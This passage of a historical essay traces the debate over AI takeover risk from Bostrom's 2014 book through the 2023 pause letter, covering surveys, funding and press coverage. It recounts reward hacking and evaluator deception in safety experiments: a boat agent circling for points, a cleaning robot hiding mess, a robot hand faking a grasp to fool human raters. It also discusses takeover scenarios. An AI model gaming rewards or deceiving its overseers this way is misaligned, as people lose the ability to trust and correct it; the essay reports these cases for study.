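rate at which intelligence grows = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from the developers. After the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

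How fast the machine improves after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine improves by the same amount every year. If it rises faster than that, progress slows even as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely enough to take seriously. In either case, one project might get so far ahead that its machine could pursue its goal across the world before anyone could stop it.

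Critics could now say which part they rejected. Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the same step in 2008, still saw no way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, questioned the top of the fraction and found surprisingly little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology much. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, a leading researcher on neural networks, questioned the bottom. He thought AI research might one day stall because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially, and he noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. He offered this as an informed guess and thought nobody could do better.

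Chalmers had also broken the argument into steps, in 2010, but fewer AI researchers had replied. Bostrom drew more replies in 2014 partly because he had a larger audience. Musk and Gates recommended his book, and reporters then sought AI researchers' views. Bengio's objection appeared in a Popular Science article about Gates. The subject had also come closer to the researchers' own work, since Bengio and his colleagues built neural networks.

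Bostrom was much vaguer about what governments or companies should do. He proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but difficult to apply, because Bostrom said little about which technologies belonged in which group.

### Three famous warnings

In October 2014 Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and, according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015), compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* quotes Hawking's prediction, in a BBC interview on 2 December, that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Bill Gates said in an online question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015 that superintelligence concerned him too. A month later Sam Altman, who ran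 the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Newspaper readers could easily have missed that Hawking, Musk and Gates had common sources, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked. Hawking and Musk both advised CSER, and Musk and Gates had both recommended Bostrom. Scientific American went further and described all three as responding to Tegmark's initiative, which gives him too much credit.

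### Puerto Rico and the letter

Tegmark's institute was less than a year old and, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, run by volunteers. It still brought many of the best-known people in AI to San Juan for a meeting from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), all three founders of DeepMind helped to organise the meeting, as did Russell, Horvitz and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. Tallinn, the institute and CSER provided money and organisational help. The organisers kept reporters out and, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI* on LessWrong, made the meeting public only after it was over.

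The main sessions mostly covered jobs, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the law on self-driving cars and other autonomous systems. Only one, held on the afternoon of 4 January and titled "science or fiction?", dealt with an intelligence explosion. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke at it, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the panel. Researchers who built the most advanced systems were now discussing Good's argument with the people who had kept writing about it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later called the meeting the turning point at which top academics began to focus on the risk.

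The organisers published an open letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 signers that day, and nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine reprinted the letter in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The text was mild. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to what Wiener had wanted in 1960. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or takeover, and the only hint of them is a reference to the panel on long-term AI futures that Horvitz had co-chaired.

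This wording allowed almost anyone to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom as signers, but also Bengio, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and soon became one of Bostrom's most prominent critics. The signatures therefore show that the researchers who signed thought work on making AI reliable was respectable, but very little about how many of them feared a takeover. Many also stood to receive grants for this work.

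### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January, eleven days after he spoke in Puerto Rico. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He probably read more into the letter than some of its signers meant, but without it he would have had only the word of philosophers and physicists that AI safety was important.

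The organisers had prepared for spending the money by attaching a long document to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), full of examples of projects that scientists could start at once. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that the institute called for proposals soon after Musk's announcement. Almost 300 teams applied, according to Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015), and on 1 July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000 of this, which left roughly $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

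The average grant was a little under $200,000. The largest was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) lists other projects, including one to teach machines to infer people's preferences from their body language and one to build a system that could explain its decisions. Some of this work is relevant to takeover, because a machine that can't tell what people want may pursue the wrong goal, and people can't check a machine whose reasons they don't understand. But engineers who weren't thinking about takeover might have proposed the same projects.

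Tegmark said in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015) that all investments so far had gone into making the systems more intelligent. This overlooks the work that Thiel and Tallinn had been funding since the 2000s, although on a much smaller scale. The new programme mattered mainly because Musk's money also went to computer scientists at ordinary universities, whereas earlier donors had mostly supported a few institutes whose staff were already worried.

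### Two surveys of experts

The most widely quoted figures from these years come from a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the results. The survey asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31%) replied, and their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

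They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The answers differed a lot between groups:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of far superhuman machines within 30 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
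| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on general machine intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Respondents also gave, on average, a 13% chance to an outcome that was merely "on balance bad", which brought the total chance of a bad result to 31%. This figure depends partly on who answered. People from the conferences on general machine intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they were both the most confident that such machines were coming and the most afraid of them. Among the most-cited authors, only 29 of whom replied, the total was 21%, which is still high for people judging their own field.

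Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came, and their invitation said that the results would go into Bostrom's book. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for almost fifty years, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To check whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three then answered, too few to settle the question, and they gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected high-level machine intelligence later than those who had.

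Müller and Bostrom quote the 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists, which included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. The old and new questions are too different for a proper comparison. But a sizeable minority of experts already believed in the danger during the quietest part of the long lull, when nobody was organising anything, so it is hard to explain the surge of 2014 by saying that experts had only just noticed it.

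Etzioni ran a rival survey in March 2016. AI Impacts, a forecasting project that Grace had helped to start, summarised it in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his one question to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long-standing contributions to the field, and 80 replied (41%). Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

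Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded in MIT Technology Review that September that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His data don't support this, because he hadn't asked whether they considered it a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years".

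The two surveys largely agree. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave only even odds of a machine that could do most human jobs by 2050, with superintelligence later still. Someone with those views would naturally have chosen Etzioni's third option, more than 25 years, which in March 2016 meant after 2041. The disagreement was over whether a danger that distant deserved attention now. Dafoe and Russell thought that anyone who said no would have to ignore climate change as well.

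In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented the book.

### Mars, Luddites and money

Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's neural network research group, made the best-known objection about timing when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The objection is a serious one because research on a distant machine may be wasted if engineers end up building a very different one. Work in the 1970s on making expert systems safe, for example, would have been wasted in this way.

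Bostrom's side mostly accepted the long timescale. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) argued that safety research would itself take several decades, so waiting until human-level machines were close would leave too little time. Its two authors expected such machines later than most AI scientists did. Overpopulation also gives unusually long warning, because it builds up over generations and people can count it as it grows. A machine that hides its intentions or improves very quickly might give no such warning. Ng's comparison works much better if takeoff is slow.

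Another complaint was that the famous people warning about AI had not done substantial work on it. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made this point about Musk, Hawking and Gates, and listed researchers who were less worried. The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of prestigious researchers who were worried. He had deliberately picked people with strong views, so his list disproved the claim that no real expert was worried, but it did not show what most experts thought.

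The same Marginal Revolution post quotes Etzioni's argument that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a machine could answer questions brilliantly without ever doing anything unasked. Such a machine is possible, but the letter Etzioni had signed described the previous 20 years of AI research as focused on "intelligent agents", meaning systems that perceive and act in some environment. The field was already trying to combine intelligence with autonomy, because a machine that can act is more useful than one that can only advise.

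Others doubted that machines would ever match people. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* argued that Hawking was wrong about computers surpassing human intelligence but partly right about the danger, because machines without human understanding could still do terrible harm. Californian computer scientists had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The argument gives good reasons to keep computers away from missiles, but it concerns mach

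failure rather than machine takeover.

Some of the criticism was abuse, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of examples, including "luddite", "technopanic" and "fear of technology". The charge of Luddism would have fit Joy, who wanted to stop some research, but it fit the 2015 campaign poorly. The campaign's leaders included DeepMind's founders and the head of two technology companies, and in the letter they signed, they looked forward to the end of disease and poverty. Etzioni similarly accused the pessimists of ignoring AI's benefits, such as fewer car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody accuses a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

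Researchers also feared for their budgets and their freedom. Yampolskiy recalls that one paper, on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, prompted senior researchers to get in touch because they worried about its effect on AI funding. He thinks developers can reasonably fear that small concessions could lead to a moratorium or a ban, although he also regards this as a conflict of interest. People who remembered the AI winters had reason to worry about what the public believed. But those winters had followed broken promises, and it is hard to find one that began because of warnings that the technology was too powerful. Investment in AI kept growing after 2015.

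Yampolskiy's account of the sceptics is unsympathetic. He compares them with people who deny climate change, but concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker because no such machine exists to test.

An objection from the left attracted less notice. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complained that Bostrom and others treated the danger as a technical problem when it was also a political one. He imagined that engineers had solved the technical part and machines did exactly what the companies that owned them needed. Companies grow by using what is left of their output after wages, payments to owners, replacement of worn-out equipment and taxes. In a market with almost no legal limits, the companies that paid people least would grow fastest and crowd out the others. Machines would take over management, and payments to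 owners would eventually fall to nothing too, because a company without owners could outgrow one that had to pay them.

In this scenario, machines take over without rebelling or following a faulty instruction. Pueyo drew some hope from it, since the rich would have as much reason as anyone to prevent it. It requires governments to stand aside for a long time, which they seldom do when many voters are losing their incomes. But it does expose a gap in the 2015 research agenda, which put most of its money into technical work.

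### What Joy had lacked

OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory backed by Musk and Altman, among others, launched publicly on 11 December 2015. Its founders intended to build advanced AI themselves and ensure that it benefited everyone. Good in 1965 and the Singularity Institute in 2000 had also responded to the danger of advanced AI by wanting to build it. A laboratory like this can test safety methods on the newest systems, but it also adds a competitor to the race that Vinge thought nobody could stop.

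Russell took a more academic route, opening the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million over two years, almost as much as all 37 teams together had received the year before. Russell traced the center's subject back to Wiener. He and Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960, and "we still have not solved it".

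Joy was also a famous technologist, but his essay led to no institution devoted to AI, partly because the technology was less advanced when he wrote. Brown and Duguid could tell Joy's readers that robots were unable to learn in any significant way, whereas by 2015 anyone with a recent phone could talk to a program that had learned to recognise speech.

What the campaigners asked for mattered at least as much. Almost any scientist who accepted Joy's call for relinquishment would have been worse off, whereas the 2015 letter offered a new subject and, within days, the money to study it. Even a computer scientist who only half agreed with Bostrom could send in a proposal. The drawback of this breadth was vagueness, since most of the thousands who had declared their support for safe AI had said nothing about takeover.

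It also helped that Musk attended the researchers' meeting and that institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley were ready to hire. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the new grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human machines. These advantages all arrived together, so comparing 2015 with 2000 can't show which of them was essential.

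### Still running five years later

Musk's first grants were for three years and had run their course by about 2018. Most of the organisations lasted longer:

- The Future of Life Institute was still running conferences and had published further open letters.
- OpenAI had grown considerably and in 2020 unveiled GPT-3, a large language model.
- Russell's centre at Berkeley was among the AI safety centres that Yampolskiy listed in 2021.
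- AI Impacts, which began in August 2014, was still working on its summary of Etzioni's survey in November 2019.
- The older institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, which the surge had enlarged rather than created, were all still open, and so was DeepMind.

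## Growth while the headlines moved elsewhere, 2016-2022

Newspapers wrote far more about AI after 2015, but most of the new articles were not about takeover. Fast and Horvitz's count of fears about losing control stops in May 2016. The evidence for the next six years comes from studies that used different newspapers and categories, and their findings don't always agree.

The French researchers Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, come closest to measuring takeover. They collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms from 47 American and British news outlets for 2015 to 2019. The yearly number rose by 163%, while coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly level. A program that they had trained on hand-labelled headlines then picked out 2,091 articles whose headlines criticised AI, and they sorted these by vocabulary. Five themes made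 up three-quarters of them:

| Theme | Share of critical articles | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Web algorithms, such as Facebook's news feed | 22% | Fairly evenly |
| The future of AI, including machines that surpass people or wipe them out | 18% | Fairly evenly |
| Jobs | 14% | Mostly 2017 and 2018 |
| Killer robots | 11% | Mostly 2017 and 2018 |
| Facial recognition | 10% | Sharp rise in 2019 |

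Eighteen per cent of 2,091 articles is about 376 in five years, or fewer than two a year for each outlet. Some of those were about machines making people useless rather than ruling them. If the number stayed level while all AI coverage grew 2.6-fold, the theme's share of AI news fell by about 60%. By Fast and Horvitz's measure this was a lull, although the number of articles hardly changed. The program judged only headlines, so it would have missed a warning from Musk in an article with a neutral headline.

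Critical articles on driverless cars also clustered in 2017 and 2018. Crépel and Cardon suggest that journalists took up the most appealing subjects first and dropped them when the technology disappointed. In 2017 companies were promising driverless cars very soon, but nobody had promised a takeover by a particular date, which may be why the takeover theme neither boomed nor collapsed.

### Did the hype peak in 2018?

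In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) collected 3,098 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo from January 2010 to May 2021. The yearly number nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, kept rising until 2018 and then fell. But Crépel and Cardon's 47 outlets show no such early peak, and the pattern in legislatures was mixed. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), mentions of AI peaked in 2018 in the British and Canadian parliaments, while the US Congress set a record in 2019. The 2018 peak in news coverage was probably limited to a few English-language outlets that had taken up the subject early.

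About 30% of Nguyen and Hekman's articles mentioned bias or discrimination, and 24% mentioned surveillance or privacy. The number of articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. These figures can't show whether takeover was losing ground, because the only risks Nguyen and Hekman searched for were bias, surveillance, cyber-attacks and misinformation. An article about machines seizing power would have counted as mentioning a risk only if it also mentioned one of those four.

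The AI Index reports a very different ranking for news worldwide. From 2017 to mid-2019, 17.7% of AI articles mentioned jobs, 2.4% bias and 0.99% killer robots. Part of the gap is due to search words. The AI Index counted any article containing "job" as mentioning jobs. For bias, it counted only "bias", "biases" and "biased", while Nguyen and Hekman also searched for words such as "racism".

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had people read a sample of 399 articles from five American papers. The share that discussed ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018. Articles about AI as a threat also reached a record in 2018, so takeover had not disappeared from the papers. But journalists wrote about threats to human existence in much vaguer terms than they used for misuse, lost jobs or privacy. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek et al.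 (2026) found that three leading American papers still emphasised current effects over speculative futures just before the boom in generative AI.

Many ordinary people still knew of the idea that AI might make computers "more powerful than us". Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots*. Some 44% had come across the idea, 45% were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely, while 16% thought it unlikely. Like other polls that prompt people with a worry, the survey doesn't show how often they thought about it.

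### Vases, boats and a robot hand

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
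- Reward hacking: it earns points for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Oversight: its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from very little feedback which stray objects are rubbish.
- Exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Wiener would have recognised most of this, but a graduate student could now test it using reinforcement learning, in which a program receives points for what it does and learns to get more of them. Suppose the robot earns ten points for a clean room and loses one for each minute it takes. If going around the vase takes two extra minutes, the robot scores two points more by breaking it, because nobody gave the vase a value. Taking points off for every change to the room would protect the vase but also discourage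 cleaning. If changes made by other people counted too, the robot would gain by stopping them from moving the furniture.

In December 2016, OpenAI researchers described a real example, a program they had trained on a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The boat went in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it caught fire and hit other boats. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players. Wiener had warned about this kind of win on points in 1960.

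In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train programs without writing down the goal. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. One program learned to predict the answers, and a second learned to behave in ways the first predicted people would like. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, because people approved of clips in which it seemed to be holding the ball. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

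None of these programs was capable of a takeover, and a boat going in circles is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. But the experiments showed that the basic mistake happens in practice, and they gave researchers something to measure. According to Burden et al., the largely theoretical field became increasingly empirical in the years after Bostrom's book.

Researchers also became quieter about why they were doing the work. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. That is a little surprising, since one agenda on their own list has "superintelligence" in its title. They offered several explanations, including that most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which make easier examples,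 and that sensational press coverage had put some academics off. If they were right about the press, fewer headlines may have helped with recruiting.

### Donors, company teams and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made AI risk a priority in 2016. *Timeline of AI safety* lists some of the grants that followed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, three times Musk's 2015 gift. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. That year it also gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2018 it began paying for fellowships in AI, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

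Open Philanthropy's giving depended on two donors who trusted its staff's reasoning, not on public alarm, and it continued after coverage in Nguyen and Hekman's four outlets had begun to fall. Other funding depended on cryptocurrency prices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a burst of donations in 2017 from people who had become rich in the cryptocurrency boom. Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because the price of Ethereum had risen.

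Companies were hiring safety researchers too. By 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams, which had worked together on the backflip experiment. A young researcher who wanted to study the problem no longer had to find a place at one of a few small institutes, and could earn a technology company's salary instead. But the employer also had products to sell and rivals to beat. OpenAI's decisions in 2019 reflected both safety concerns and commercial pressure. It initially held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, which started an argument about what laboratories should publish. The same year, it created a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

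Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI in 2016, left at the end of 2020. He, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to do safety research on large models they built themselves. OpenAI's founders had given much the same reason in 2015, and Anthropic likewise added a competitor to the race. Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors in 2016, also left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Disagreement inside OpenAI had led to both new organisations within about a year, and few members of the public noticed.

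### From Asilomar to the quarrel over ethics

To try to keep the researchers together, the Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants had supported. The principles went well beyond the 2015 letter. One was that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another was that systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled. The signers included Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but they were not binding.

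Many other organisations then wrote principles, mostly about issues other than takeover risk. The AI Index examined 59 such documents and found that the most common topics were fairness, transparency and the ability to explain a system's decisions. In a sample of 3,661 news articles about AI ethics from August 2018 to August 2019, 32% were about such guidelines.

By then, people who worried about present harms and people who worried about takeover had begun to form separate camps, usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes each camp's criticisms of the other. Critics on the ethics side accused safety researchers of assigning probabilities to disasters without evidence. They also thought that safety researchers, as a mostly white, male and highly educated group, found extinction more interesting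 than discrimination because discrimination was unlikely to affect them. Safety researchers replied that their critics dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI without a good argument, and that if it was coming, working only on bias was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of this to one disagreement about facts. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build machines they can't control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. But both groups distrust technology companies and want regulation, and many people belong to neither.

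Events in December 2020 show how much the two camps had in common. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. That same month, Amodei announced that he was leaving OpenAI. People in both camps were uneasy about how companies were developing large language models, but they didn't join forces.

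The ethics side also complained that safety research took money and attention from present harms. The complaint is more convincing about attention than about money, since donors motivated by fear of extinction might not have paid for research on bias. Bias and surveillance received substantial press coverage before 2022. Research on takeover had richer donors, although some safety researchers dispute that there was any imbalance.

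### Asking the researchers themselves

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere ran much larger surveys than Müller and Bostrom had. They wrote to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, which avoided relying on meetings of the already worried:

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of machines that outdo workers at every task | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction |
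|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | About 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The 2023 figures replace the older ones, though the samples are not quite comparable because the 2023 survey covered more conferences. In one year, the expected date became 13 years earlier, while the median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed the same.

The 5% is a median, so half of respondents gave that figure or higher. It also covers outcomes other than takeover. In 2022 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median was 10%, but only 162 people answered. Campaigners later quoted this result as the view of half of all AI researchers.

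Critics focused on the people who hadn't replied. In 2016 Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. If all 352 answered the question about outcomes, at least 176 of them gave 5% or more, which is 11% of everyone invited. If all the non-respondents would also have given 5% or more, the true share would be 89%. The replies alone can't show where between 11% and 89% the true share lies, though neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents on matters such as seniority and citations and found fairly small differences, but this can't show whether worried people were more likely to reply.

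Wording also greatly affected the forecasts. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast in the 2016 survey was a 50% chance within 45 years. For machines that could do every occupation, it was a 50% chance within 122 years, although an occupation is made up of tasks. People who are this inconsistent about dates are unlikely to have precise views about extinction. The surveys are better evidence that concern was common among people who built these systems, at a time when journalists mostly wrote about other things. Critch and Krueger report that 48% of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority than it had, and only 12% wanted a lower one.

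### The FTX Future Fund

Funding looked most secure shortly before much of it disappeared. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the Future Fund to pay for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term dangers. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments by the end of June, and about $160 million in total by September.

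FTX ran out of money in November 2022. On the 10th, the whole staff of its Future Fund resigned, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Researchers who had hired people or given up other jobs because they expected this money now had to look for funding elsewhere.

Even recipients who had already been paid risked losing the money, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover what it gave away shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million. In 2023 FTX's new managers went to court for details of the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

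Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it, but it couldn't replace all the money. Moskovitz's shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen steeply that year, and Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in this area while it decided how much stricter to be. In September 2022 the Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million each for essays that changed its staff's minds about AI. Open Philanthropy replaced that contest in 2023 with a similar one whose prizes totaled $225,000.

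Anthropic did much better. FTX had supplied about $500 million of the $580 million Anthropic raised in April 2022, but Anthropic kept the money because FTX had received shares in return. FTX's managers sold the shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying its customers.

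## The peak of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people who had only read about AI began talking to it. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, while Microsoft and Google hurried to put similar programs into their own products. That November, ministers from more than two dozen countries met in England to discuss the risks of such systems, including that they might escape human control.

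### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that was much more demanding than the mild one of 2015. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and governments should impose it if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. In the meantime, the laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

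The 2015 letter had not mentioned takeover. The new one asked about propaganda and automated jobs, then whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its notes cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the paper on language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. If this was an attempt to win over the ethics camp, it failed, as Gebru and her co-authors criticised the letter within days for dwelling on hypothetical dangers.

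According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers by 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of the image-generator company Stability AI. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) named several philosophers who signed, among them Huw Price, who had helped found the Cambridge centre on existential risk. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000. The letter leaked before the institute could check names, so pranksters added people who had never signed.

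Even the genuine signatures are a poor guide to how many people feared a takeover. In interviews with 37 signers, many said they had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and that existential risk was not their main concern. But they all thought companies were releasing advanced systems too fast.

The proposal was much narrower than Bill Joy's relinquishment because it applied only to the largest training runs, which a handful of companies could afford. The institute argued that these companies might welcome a joint pause, since each was racing mainly because the others were. It told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. The institute admitted that six months was also too short for most of what the letter asked for.

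No major laboratory announced a pause. Musk, who had signed, announced an AI company of his own in July.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly". Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun of Meta.

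DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wanted scientists to stop scaling AI up until they knew whether they could control it. Much of what he told reporters was about other dangers, such as convincing fake images, lost jobs and "bad actors".

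Hinton based his argument about timing on extrapolation, telling people to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". His experience made him unusually well placed to judge how fast the field had moved, but it was less useful for judging whether a machine smarter than people would try to take control, because nobody had built one.

His departure mattered partly because he had helped invent the technology he was warning about. When Wiener warned about learning machines in 1960, the engineer who had built the best-known one told the public not to worry. In 2023, politicians could still turn for reassurance to LeCun, a distinguished expert who thought the fears were misplaced, but they could no longer assume that the people who understood the machines were calm about them.

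### The Statement on AI Risk

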